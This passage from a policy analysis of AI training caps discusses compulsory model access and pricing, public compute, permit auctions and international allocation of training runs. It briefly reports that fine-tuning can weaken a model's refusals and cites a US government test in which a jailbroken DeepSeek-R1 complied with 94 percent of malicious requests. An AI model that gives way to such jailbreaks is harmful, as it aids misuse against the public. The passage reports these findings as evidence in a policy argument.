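Engineers can also learn how an invention works from its patent, but they learn little about how to train a better model by studying an existing model's weights. The AI equivalents of the follow-on inventions that Watzinger and colleagues counted would include new training methods, which MIRI's draft would mostly forbid, and new applications, which it would allow. Bell's patents also expired after 17 years, whereas an old model could remain among the strongest for as long as the cap and research ban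 lasted.

The 17 percent figure therefore isn't a forecast for AI. But the study gives some reason to expect small firms to benefit most from compulsory access, if they can reach customers without the owner's permission.

### Setting the price

A right to buy access to a model on equal terms may be worth little if the model's owner sets the price. The owner can charge competitors a high price and still offer equal terms by charging its own product division the same amount, because that money stays inside the company.

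Suppose a model's owner charges $10 per million output tokens, OpenAI's list price for GPT-6.2 Sol at the start of December 2026, and its costs are the same share of sales as Anthropic's were in the first half of 2026. The owner then spends about $1.50 of the $10 on serving customers and at least $3.60 on training, research and internal use of the model. A newcomer that builds a product on the model charges its customers $12 per million tokens and spends $3 per million on its own software, sales and support.

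| Access price per million tokens | Newcomer's margin | Owner's income above serving cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 (list price) | −$1.00 | $8.50 |
| $5.10 (serving cost and all research) | $3.90 | $3.60 |
| $1.53 (serving cost and the final training run) | $7.47 | $0.03 |
| $1.50 (serving cost only) | $7.50 | None |

Recovering the cost of the final training run adds little to the price per token if the model's owner has large sales. A run the size of Grok 4's costs about $500 million at MIRI's rough price, or $100 million a year over five years. At $10 per million tokens, an owner with Anthropic's annual sales of about $33 billion would sell 3.3 billion blocks of a million tokens a year, so 3 cents per block would cover the cost. An owner with a hundredth of those sales would need $3 per block. A single price based on the largest owner's costs could therefore bankrupt a smaller owner.

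Owners would argue that the final training run depended on years of experiments and failed models, so the access price should cover those costs too. This is reasonable, but the regulator would then have to decide which past research to include. That decision would change the price far more than whether to include the cost of the final run.

The newcomer would probably not keep a margin of $7.50 for long, because its competitors could buy at the same price. Competition would push the price of the finished product down towards $4.50, and customers would get most of the benefit.

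A higher access price also lets the owner undercut its customers. At an access price of $5.10, the newcomer must charge $8.10 to cover its costs, while a similar product costs the owner only $4.50 to supply. If the owner charges $7, it earns $2.50, and a newcomer that matches that price loses $1.10. European lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and in *TeliaSonera* the Court of Justice held that it can be an abuse even if the input isn't indispensable. A regulator could prevent it by forbidding the owner to sell its own product for less than the access price plus $3.

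An owner paid only its serving cost makes no profit from rivals, so it has little reason to repair or update the model for them and may retire it as soon as the law allows. A maintenance budget of $200 million a year would add only about 6 cents per million tokens at Anthropic's volume. Under a low cap, a sensible price would cover serving, maintenance and a modest profit, since there would be little frontier research left to fund. Under Aguirre's cap, the price should also contribute to research, or companies would hesitate to fund new models. The Bell decree similarly made old patents free but allowed royalties on new ones.

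Cheap access would also increase demand, which Anthropic already can't meet. At $1.50, customers might want several times as many tokens as the owner's chips could produce. The regulator would have to ration tokens or give newcomers access to the weights so they could run the model on chips they rented.

### Who may use dangerous abilities

Wider access gives more people a chance to misuse a model. An owner required to supply everyone might be slower to close suspicious accounts. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, and training another model on its outputs can pass dangerous skills to one with no safeguards. Every licensee that holds the weights is also another target for thieves.

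Tiered access would put stricter conditions on more dangerous kinds of access. Almost anyone could use the ordinary interface. A firm that wanted to fine-tune a model would have to identify itself and let testers check the changed model. Security teams at hospitals and banks could apply to use the model's full hacking abilities for defensive work. A firm that licensed the weights could run them only in an inspected data centre and could not take a copy away.

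An independent body should decide who qualifies, because an owner that denies access on safety grounds may also be shutting out a competitor. When OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor, it cited both its responsibility for how customers use Astra and its bad experience with Musk's companies. Three months later it agreed to supply Astra to Cursor. The new protections may have solved the problem, but outsiders can't check because the companies haven't published them. An independent body would have had to give reasons for both decisions. It could also apply its rules to the owner's product teams, so they don't get a dangerous ability before equally trustworthy rivals do.

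The body would depend on the owner for much of its information, and an owner could exaggerate a danger to keep competitors out. Slow approvals would harm a start-up with six months of funding more than they would Microsoft, and large firms already have the security staff needed to qualify. Fixed deadlines, the body's own testers and a quick appeals process would help. In Europe, an owner that followed the body's decision could also cite it as an objective justification for refusing supply.

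The safest forms of access would let newcomers build products but leave them dependent on incumbents for the model. Only access to the weights would end that dependence, and a body concerned about catastrophe would be most reluctant to license those.

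## Public compute, auctioned permits and reserves for newcomers

Compulsory access lets a newcomer use a model that somebody else trained. To train its own model, the newcomer needs chips. It also needs a permit if the law limits the number of training runs as well as their size. A government can supply the chips through a public computing programme and decide who gets the permits.

### What governments had built by late 2026

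The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on computers that federal agencies and companies provide. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot started with computing power equal to about 5,000 H100 chips. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators have used it. The projects described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include identifying crop pests, planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer and testing whether attackers can make coding assistants insert malicious code, but none is an attempt to build a frontier model.

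In September 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre. The money pays for coordination, a portal, training and user support, so it won't add much computing power. NSF's budget is also uncertain. The agency received $8.75 billion last year, but President Trump asked for $4 billion for 2027 and a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

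The national laboratories can award larger grants of compute. OLCF (2026), the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists a grant of 1.3 million node-hours on the Aurora supercomputer to Qubit Pharmaceuticals, which is building foundation models for drug discovery. Each Aurora node has six Intel GPUs. Even if the GPUs ran at a tenth of their peak speed, the grant would cover roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's limit for a training run.

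Britain's AI Research Resource has two machines: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). Neither grew between July 2025 and April 2026, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government has promised over £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030, according to DSIT (2026), the responsible ministry. In August the government added the chipmaker AMD as a partner, but *AI Research Resource* (2026) still listed only the two original sites.

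Researchers, small companies and start-ups can use the British machines for free, but the grants are too small for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows. Such a run takes about 700,000 hours on one H100 at 40 percent of peak speed. The largest British grant, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered up to 150,000 hours, about a fifth of that. Small companies can still apply for 20,000 hours to develop a product before its launch. Using all those hours for one run would give them about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 3 percent of the draft's limit but enough to require inspectors' approval.

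The European Union has 19 AI factories, public supercomputing centres that also offer free support to start-ups and small firms. In July 2026 it invited companies to build up to seven much larger gigafactories. These will receive up to €10 billion of EU and national money, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Governments will buy computing time from the private consortia that run them, and EuroHPC JU expects this guaranteed demand to attract more than €20 billion of private investment (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

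None of the gigafactories exists yet. The EU planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the sites to open within 18 months. In November it moved one of its two tender deadlines to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to commit funding. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each site to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so a gigafactory measured against it would need at least 72,000 to 96,000.

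California's CalCompute is further behind. The state's 2025 AI safety law provides for a public cloud, but only if the legislature funds it, according to California Compute, a coalition that supports the plan. CalCompute was missing from the state budget after a May 2026 review, so an independent group formed the planning consortium with the state's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. A state agency has suggested paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification bodies. Meanwhile, California has negotiated a half-price contract for its agencies to use Claude.

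### Public machines and private fleets

The table assumes that every chip performs like an H100 at 40 percent of peak speed. The gigafactories will probably have newer chips and would finish sooner.

| Machines | Chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot at its start | 5,000 | 6 days | 16 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5 days | 15 years |
| One EU gigafactory, planned | 72,000–96,000 | 7–10 hours | 10–13 months |
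| xAI's Colossus, first 200,000 chips | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 25 minutes | 17 days |

Public machines are also shared among many projects, whereas OpenAI can decide for itself how to use its chips. Private computing power is also growing fast. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading systems has doubled every nine months. At that rate, they would become about 100 times as powerful in five years, so a twentyfold British expansion over the same period would still leave Britain five times further behind.

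### What $100 million buys

The level of the cap determines whether these measures matter to a newcomer. At MIRI's price, $100 million pays for 100 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, one run of 10^26 FLOP, or a tenth of a run at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP.

Under MIRI's cap, public money that now looks trivial beside the leading developers' budgets could fund many newcomers. NSF is already offering about $100 million for around ten state and regional AI hubs. A hub that spent its whole share on training could do ten runs at the limit. NSF also announced that the cloud company Voltage Park has donated a million H100-hours to NAIRR, enough for one such run with some time left over.

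The same programmes are small compared with the cost of a training run at Aguirre's cap. One such run would cost more than a tenth of NSF's last annual budget, or a quarter of the budget the president has proposed for it. The Allen Institute for AI is leading an effort to build open models for science with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Spending all of that on a single run would reach only 15 percent of the cap.

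These prices cover only the final training run. If experiments and failed attempts take nine-tenths of a newcomer's computing budget, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, $100 million supports about ten serious developers under MIRI's cap. That is still a lot of new developers for the money, but MIRI's is the cap under which they could not match the old models.

A newcomer with access to cheap training runs would still need data and staff. NAIRR helps with scientific datasets, but a company building a general assistant needs far more than those. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of people who completed AI doctorates in 2023 went into private industry. Public laboratories can rarely match the pay. Time limits on grants also make experiments harder. A British start-up has to use its 20,000 hours within three months, which leaves little time to learn from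 a failure and try again.

The largest gap in public compute programmes may be capacity for serving customers. The programmes mostly pay for research, so a start-up has to find other chips once it has something to sell. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering 2.5 billion prompts a day, about as many as OpenAI received in 2025, takes roughly 10^27 FLOP a year. Isambard-AI would need more than ten years to do that much computation. A newcomer can begin with far fewer users, but if it succeeds it will soon be renting from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The EU's gigafactories could help because they will offer inference as well as training, and a government could go further by agreeing in advance to buy the newcomer's product.

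Incumbents may also supply the public programme. NAIRR's private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, so some of its users first do AI research with those companies' products. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI association, wants the EU to reject any gigafactory consortium that a large non-European cloud company controls. Such a rule would protect the programme's independence, but it could also protect European cloud companies from competition.

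### Sharing out a fixed number of runs

Permits are valuable only if the law limits the total number of runs. For example, a government could allow 100 runs at the cap each year and issue a permit for each.

It could give them away according to past use. In the emissions markets that Bornstein and Bedi describe, each company i receives

A_i = γ × H_i,

where H_i is its past emissions and γ is a fraction that shrinks over time. Applied to training, a firm that did 40 of last year's runs would receive about 40 permits. A newcomer has no past runs, so it would receive none, whatever the value of γ. This is grandfathering in its purest form, and it would turn the premise that incumbents stay ahead into law.

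Benchmarking, the most common way to give away emissions allowances, rewards efficiency. A steelmaker receives allowances for each tonne of steel it makes, based on the emissions of an efficient plant. If it pollutes less than the benchmark, it can sell its spare allowances. An efficient newcomer does better under this rule than under grandfathering, but it still has to start producing before it qualifies for allowances.

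An auction applies the same rules to every bidder. The government can learn from the price what a permit is worth, and the proceeds could fund public compute. But an incumbent may be willing to pay more than a newcomer simply to keep the newcomer out of the market. If an incumbent would earn $100 million without a new rival and $60 million with one, the permit is worth up to $40 million to the incumbent, even if it never uses the permit. A newcomer that expects to earn $20 million would lose the auction. A government can reduce this problem by limiting how many permits one company may buy and by cancelling unused ones.

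A newcomers' reserve sets aside some permits for firms that own no model trained above the cap and no large chip fleet. The government could sell these permits in a separate auction or give them out by lottery. If they come out of the original 100, the total stays the same and each permit a newcomer gets is one fewer for incumbents. If the government adds ten permits on top, incumbents will complain less, but the number of runs rises by a tenth.

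Trading lets a company that needs fewer runs sell its permits to one that needs more. Under a safety law, the trading rules must never let a buyer combine ten permits into one run ten times as large. Banking, which means saving permits for later, is fairly harmless in a carbon market but risky for AI training, because a saved permit allows more effective compute every year as algorithms improve. A company could also save permits for years and then use them all at once.

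### Carbon, refrigerants and fish

When the EU's carbon market opened in 2005, power companies received nearly all their allowances free. They raised electricity prices anyway, because every allowance they used was one they could no longer sell. In 2006 the economists Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated that German and Dutch generators passed on 60 to 100 percent of the carbon price. With carbon at €20 a tonne, a coal plant emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour would add €11 to €18 to the price of each megawatt-hour. Since 2013 most generators have had to buy their allowances, and the EU now auctions more than half of the total.

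Owners of AI models would behave similarly. A free permit to train would be worth as much to an incumbent as a purchased one, so the incumbent would charge customers the same price either way and keep the money it would have spent on the permit.

The EU also set aside 5 percent of its allowances for new entrants between 2013 and 2020. It used 300 million of them to finance clean energy projects, which left about 480 million, and companies claimed less than half of those. An established steelmaker could count as a new entrant by enlarging one of its plants. A reserve for AI newcomers would therefore have to define them by who owns the company, since Google could qualify with every model if the only test were whether a project was new.

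American rules on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that strongly warm the climate, combine a falling cap with a reserve. The cap started at 90 percent of a historical baseline in 2022, fell to 60 percent in 2024 and is due to reach 15 percent in 2036. The Environmental Protection Agency gave most allowances free to existing producers and importers, based on their past business. It initially held back a little under 3 percent for several kinds of latecomers, including new importers. A company that transfers allowances normally has to give up an extra 5 percent of the amount, so trading slightly reduces total supply.

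That charge is a tax on entry, since newcomers are more likely than incumbents to need to buy allowances. The falling limit hurts newcomers more, because as the total shrinks, each remaining allowance becomes more valuable and holders have less reason to sell. An AI law that lowers the number of permitted runs over time could prevent some of this by reserving a fixed number of runs for newcomers, rather than a fixed share. If the total fell from 100 runs in the first year to 30 later, a reserve of ten runs would grow from a tenth of the total to a third.

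Ownership of tradable permits can become concentrated even when the initial distribution is fairly broad, as happened with Iceland's fishing quotas. Iceland gave vessel owners permanent shares of the catch, mostly according to their past catches, and let them trade. The ten largest companies held roughly a quarter of the quota in the early 1990s and around half by the mid-2010s. Efficient companies bought out smaller ones, which is partly the purpose of making quotas tradable. Icelandic law limits any one company to 12 percent of the quota, so eight companies could legally hold 96 percent.

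Alaska's halibut fishery is stricter: it limits owners to around 1 percent of the quota in most areas and requires many of them to be on board when the fish are caught. The AI equivalent would be a permit that only the firm training the model may hold. Incumbents and investors could then no longer collect permits and rent them out, but a failing start-up could not recover much by selling its permit.

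### The AI cap-and-trade proposal

Bornstein and Bedi propose such a market for AI, but their aim is to reduce companies' energy use. They also hope that efficient smaller firms can earn money by selling allowances. Their cap covers the power used for inference, not training, so it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. They exclude training because they fear a cap on development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

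In their model, a company chooses how many FLOP to use, x. More FLOP improve its AI, and each costs a. The company maximises

u = −x^(−k) − a × x,

where k describes how quickly extra FLOP improve performance. Without a market, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Now give the company an allowance F, and let it buy or sell FLOP at a price b. Every FLOP it uses is one it can't sell, so its real cost per FLOP becomes a + b, and the best choice falls to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). Companies therefore always use fewer FLOP than they would without the market.

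With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the company uses 10 units without trading and about 7.1 with trading, a reduction of 29 percent. If it received 10 units free, it sells the other 2.9 and its utility rises from −0.20 to −0.18. If it received none, it has to buy all 7.1 and its utility falls to −0.28. The company gains only if its free allowance is larger than about 8.3 units.

Under the formula, how much compute a company uses does not depend on the size of its free allowance. A generous allocation to an incumbent would therefore make it richer without changing its behaviour, much as free carbon allowances did for power companies.

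The model also takes the price b as given, which matters for the claim that companies can gain from the cap. In a real market, every allowance sold has a buyer. If all companies were like the one above and each received 10 units, they would all want to sell, and the price would collapse. At any price where purchases and sales balance, the payments cancel out, and companies are on average worse off than without the cap. Some can still gain, but only at the expense of others. This is not an argument against a cap whose benefits go to the public.

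Whether the losers would be incumbents depends on how allowances are allocated, and the proposed allocation is less friendly to newcomers than Bornstein and Bedi suggest. Only companies above a certain level of FLOP use would take part and receive allowances. A small start-up would be exempt, so it would avoid the cost but have no allowances to sell. Participating companies would receive allowances in proportion to the FLOP they already use, because Bornstein and Bedi consider it unfair to give OpenAI no more than a much smaller firm. The formula also includes an adjustment for each company, which regulators could reduce to penalise monopolistic conduct. They could use the same adjustment to favour newcomers.

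The benchmark is watts per FLOP, so a company that halves its energy use per operation could perform twice as many operations with the same allowance. That is reasonable for climate policy, but a law meant to limit the size of training runs would have to count FLOP directly.

### Letting newcomers in without adding risk

Under MIRI's cap, public compute looks like the better tool. If MIRI is right that runs of 10^24 FLOP are safe under its research ban, a hundred more would add little danger, so there is no strong reason to ration them. Training on a public machine may even be easier to supervise, since the machine is already in a declared building and the operator can keep its own records of each run.

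However, MIRI's draft could accidentally create a limited supply of permits, because inspectors only have time to approve so many training runs. If they handled applications in order of arrival, a firm with a million chips could fill the queue by submitting thousands. Guaranteeing newcomers a set number of reviews each month would cost almost nothing and would probably help them more than another public cluster.

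Under Aguirre's cap, each run could produce the strongest model in the world, so the number of runs matters as well as their size. The safest way to admit new developers is to fix the total number of permits and reserve some for newcomers, because their runs then replace some of the incumbents' runs instead of adding to them. Risk could still rise somewhat if the newcomers had weaker security or less experience with dangerous models, so they should have to pass the same safety checks as everyone else. The government could auction the remaining permits and limit how many each company may hold.

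Incumbents could capture any of these designs, some much more easily than others. Allocation by past use favours them automatically, so they need no further lobbying once it is adopted. Committees that choose among applicants for public compute or reserved permits are open to influence, and established firms can afford better applications. A lottery among qualified newcomers is harder to manipulate, but an incumbent could enter through a start-up it secretly controls. Rules on common ownership would have to cover loans, exclusive cloud contracts and rights to buy the start-up later, since any of these could give an incumbent control without a majority of the shares.

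A reserved permit for 10^27 FLOP is also little use to a firm that can't raise a billion dollars. The government could pair it with public computing time, but paying for one such run a year would use up the EU's €10 billion for gigafactories in about a decade. If the government offered the permit alone, it would probably go to a start-up with a very rich backer, such as xAI in 2023.

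## Dividing training capacity between countries

A government that caps training at home can decide who gets permits. Under an international cap, governments would have to negotiate this with one another, and they start from very unequal positions.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) puts the United States' share of world AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. The memo proposes that mid-sized economies build advanced AI together. Its American and Chinese shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which come from a dataset of 500 supercomputers. The memo's chart shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the older shares come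 from a fairly small sample.

A newer and broader estimate from Epoch AI, based on customs data, gives the United States 72 percent of the compute installed since 2022 and China about 10 percent. The Chinese figure includes chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but smuggling makes it uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock of compute and a third of China's.

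These shares will change before any treaty takes effect. Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the capacity of European AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, if developers build most of what they have announced. A treaty that froze shares early would therefore suit China better than Europe.

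Negotiators would also have to decide which country a data centre's compute counts towards. The UN telecommunications agency ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that only 32 countries host data centres suitable for advanced AI. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. An Amazon site in Germany would count as European by location and American by ownership. If the treaty counted location, a country could raise its share by attracting foreign data centres without gaining any control over what is trained in them.

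### Who would decide

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China control over every country's training runs, rather than assigning each country a number of runs. Besides the vetoes and inspectors described earlier, they control amendments, which take effect once the Executive Council agrees. Other parties can only make recommendations, which the Council may ignore. The Council can invite selected countries to its discussions, but they get no vote. Its consensus is also required for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. As long as the United States and China are the Council's only two members, each can block an inspection of its own territory, which no other country can do.

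Scher and colleagues say the Council resembles the 35-member Board of Governors that oversees international nuclear inspections. Most of that board's members have no nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can respond quickly, and they expect that other powerful states might negotiate their way onto it. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, but the conference could not change the agreement.

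A country without a seat would find it very hard to leave. It would have to give a year's notice and either place every chip cluster larger than 16 H100s under Council-approved control or make the chips permanently unusable. The other parties could still use sabotage or military force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These rules make sense if one such project could kill everyone, but they also mean that a country unhappy with its treatment couldn't leave and keep its computing power.

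AI 2040 leaves more to diplomacy. Under its rule, as quoted in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, countries ban training practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents argue and threaten each other, and China eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

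A critic in that discussion objected that this isn't a decision procedure. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. AI 2040 instead lets each side destroy the other's data centres if it accepts losing its own, and offers no settled way to resolve a dispute before that point. He suspected that it lacks one because any procedure the United States accepted would probably be unacceptable to China. If other countries had votes, they could decide between the two, and neither would want to be outvoted.

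One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better system if someone could design one. Even without one, he argued, research open to public view and a credible threat against cheating would greatly improve on the present, and countries could settle disputes case by case. The critic answered that leaders would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who disagree with one another, to tell them that an AI project had become dangerous.

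The plan would probably improve on an unregulated race, but that doesn't answer the critic's point that governments might refuse to sign it. A rule based on bargaining power also offers little to a country that has none. Kenya could read the published research but would have almost no influence over which techniques were banned.

Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", to own a frontier developer together. They propose collective governance and guaranteed access for members, and cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a precedent. CERN's members contribute according to national income, but each has one vote on its council. That voting rule would give Belgium far more influence than either of the other plans would, though only over the joint project. The proposal doesn't depend on a compute cap, and the United States and China would remain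 free to build whatever they liked.

### Three ways to divide a thousand runs

Suppose a treaty allows 1,000 training runs at the cap each year and divides them among countries. The table uses Epoch AI's newer compute shares for the United States and China and the older 5 percent figure for the European Union. The other two columns use a world population of about 8.3 billion and the 193 member states of the United Nations.

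| | By existing compute | By population | Equally by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 720 | 42 | 5 |
| China | 100 | 170 | 5 |
| European Union (27 states) | 50 | 54 | 140 |
| All other states (164) | 130 | 734 | 850 |

Dividing training capacity by existing compute would grandfather each country's current share. The United States would sign most readily, since it would keep its advantage over every other country. China would have to officially accept about one-seventh of the American allocation. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would share 130 runs with 163 other countries, most of which have no suitable data centre.

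Division by population would cut the American allocation by 94 percent, so the Senate would almost certainly reject it. China would gain, and India would get about 178 runs, slightly more than China. The United States, China and India would all oppose an equal division among countries, because Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same rights as each of them. The European Union would do very well under this rule if its members counted separately, but badly if they counted as one.

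A compromise could guarantee every state one run and divide the other 807 in proportion to existing compute. The United States would then get 582, China 82, the European Union 67 and everyone else 269. Even the poorest country would have a right to train, and the United States would get about a fifth fewer runs than under the first formula. China would also lose runs, so it would probably demand that the formula give some weight to population.

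How hard countries would fight over these numbers depends on the cap. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, all 1,000 runs would need only as much compute as a single run at Aguirre's limit. Even at 40 percent of peak speed, the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents could complete them with less than half a percent of a year's capacity, so there would be little reason to limit the number of runs so tightly. A country's five runs would cost about $5 million. At Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same chips could complete only about 210 runs in a year, even if they did nothing else. Five runs would cost about $5 billion, so most countries couldn't afford to use their rights.

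### Unequal treaties and whether they lasted

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's largest warships. For every five tons it allowed the United States and Britain each, it allowed Japan three, and France and Italy about 1.7 each. Japan had wanted 3.5. It accepted less partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The United States also had the industry to outbuild Japan by much more than five to three, so the limit protected Japan as well as restricting it.

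The ratio held for about 14 years, but the competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Japanese nationalists came to see their country's lower ratio as an insult. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in December 1934 and left at the end of 1936. China's position now is similar in that a fixed ratio might leave it with more than it would have without a deal, if export controls keep reducing its share. But division by existing compute would offer China one-seventh of the American allowance, much less than the three-fifths Japan came to reject.

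The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other countries that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Disarmament, the other half of the treaty's bargain, has gone worse. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear states still have weapons, and China is building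 more. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the countries without weapons could no longer make renewal depend on disarmament.

MIRI's draft would be fairer than the NPT in one way, because its ban on large training runs would bind the United States and China too. But it would run indefinitely and let both countries keep their strongest models. If other countries accept these terms in return for promises of access, they should ask for fixed quantities and dates, and for a right to reopen the agreement if those promises are broken, because the NPT's "good faith" clause gave non-nuclear states very little they could enforce.

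*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. This would give countries without chips a concrete reason to join, but the countries that make chips would control access to them.

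The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries easier terms. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay compliance for ten years and increase their use in the meantime. From 1990, richer countries paid into a fund that covered the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The fund's executive committee has seven members each from developed and developing countries. China and India joined the treaty only after the parties had agreed on the fund. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

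This bargain has held best. Developed countries stopped nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main target, by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and every UN member ratified the treaty. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. The goal was zero for every country, so the unequal treatment was temporary.

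An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's funding and balanced committee more easily than its later deadlines for developing countries. A few more years of making refrigerators with CFCs in India did limited damage, but MIRI fears that one sufficiently advanced model could be fatal wherever it was trained. Letting newcomers exceed the cap for ten years would make sense only if they stopped at the level of models already in use. Substitutes for CFCs also worked about as well as CFCs, whereas a country that gave up training frontier models would have no equally good substitute unless other countries guaranteed it access to theirs.

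### The case for keeping an American lead

Some people in the leading country don't want to share training capacity at all. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. It warns that the Chinese Communist Party could use frontier AI for automated repression and military advantage. It also argues, on safety grounds, that developers in a close race will release models sooner and test them less.

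Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would go best while the United States has a large lead. As evidence that a close race is dangerous, it reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a version of DeepSeek-R1, under a common jailbreak, complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures support concern about Chinese safeguards, but they don't show that Beijing would accept limits more readily if it were further behind.

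In the online discussion of AI 2040, the plan's author observed that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, which implies that the side pulling ahead has less. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are those Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

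If a cap exempted old models, this would become a dispute about when the cap should start, because a low cap and a ban on research would largely preserve whatever gap existed on the first day. At the recent rate of progress, the average Chinese lag of seven months is roughly 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and a US lead of 12 to 24 months would be 14 to 28 points. If the United States expected its lead to grow, it would gain by waiting, while China would gain by signing early. If both governments made the same forecast, they might never want the agreement at the same time.

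Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because cheap Chinese models compete with its own. That doesn't refute its argument. However, its proposal would be hard to combine with an agreement that Chinese leaders would see as fair. A US government that wanted both could offer China a fixed share of new training without sharing older American models. China might accept if the alternative were a shrinking share and no limit on American training.

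### What to offer countries without frontier models

The easiest offer to make is guaranteed access to existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage countries to join. Under MIRI's cap, access to existing models would be the most valuable benefit a country could get, because nothing it trained itself would be as good. But Abecassis and colleagues warn that a supplier could copy sensitive data, withhold its models' best abilities or cut off service. A treaty could reduce that danger by requiring owners to keep working copies in inspected data centres in other countries, which would continue to run them during a dispute. As with escrow, each extra site would give thieves another target.

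A joint laboratory would give its members a model of their own. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries save a lot by sharing the cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the cluster it uses from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Under Aguirre's cap, the largest permitted run would stop growing. A run at the limit would cost each of 20 members about $50 million. If experiments cost nine times as much as the final run, as they did at OpenAI, each member would pay about $500 million in total. Canada or Japan could afford that, but it would be a large expense for Portugal.

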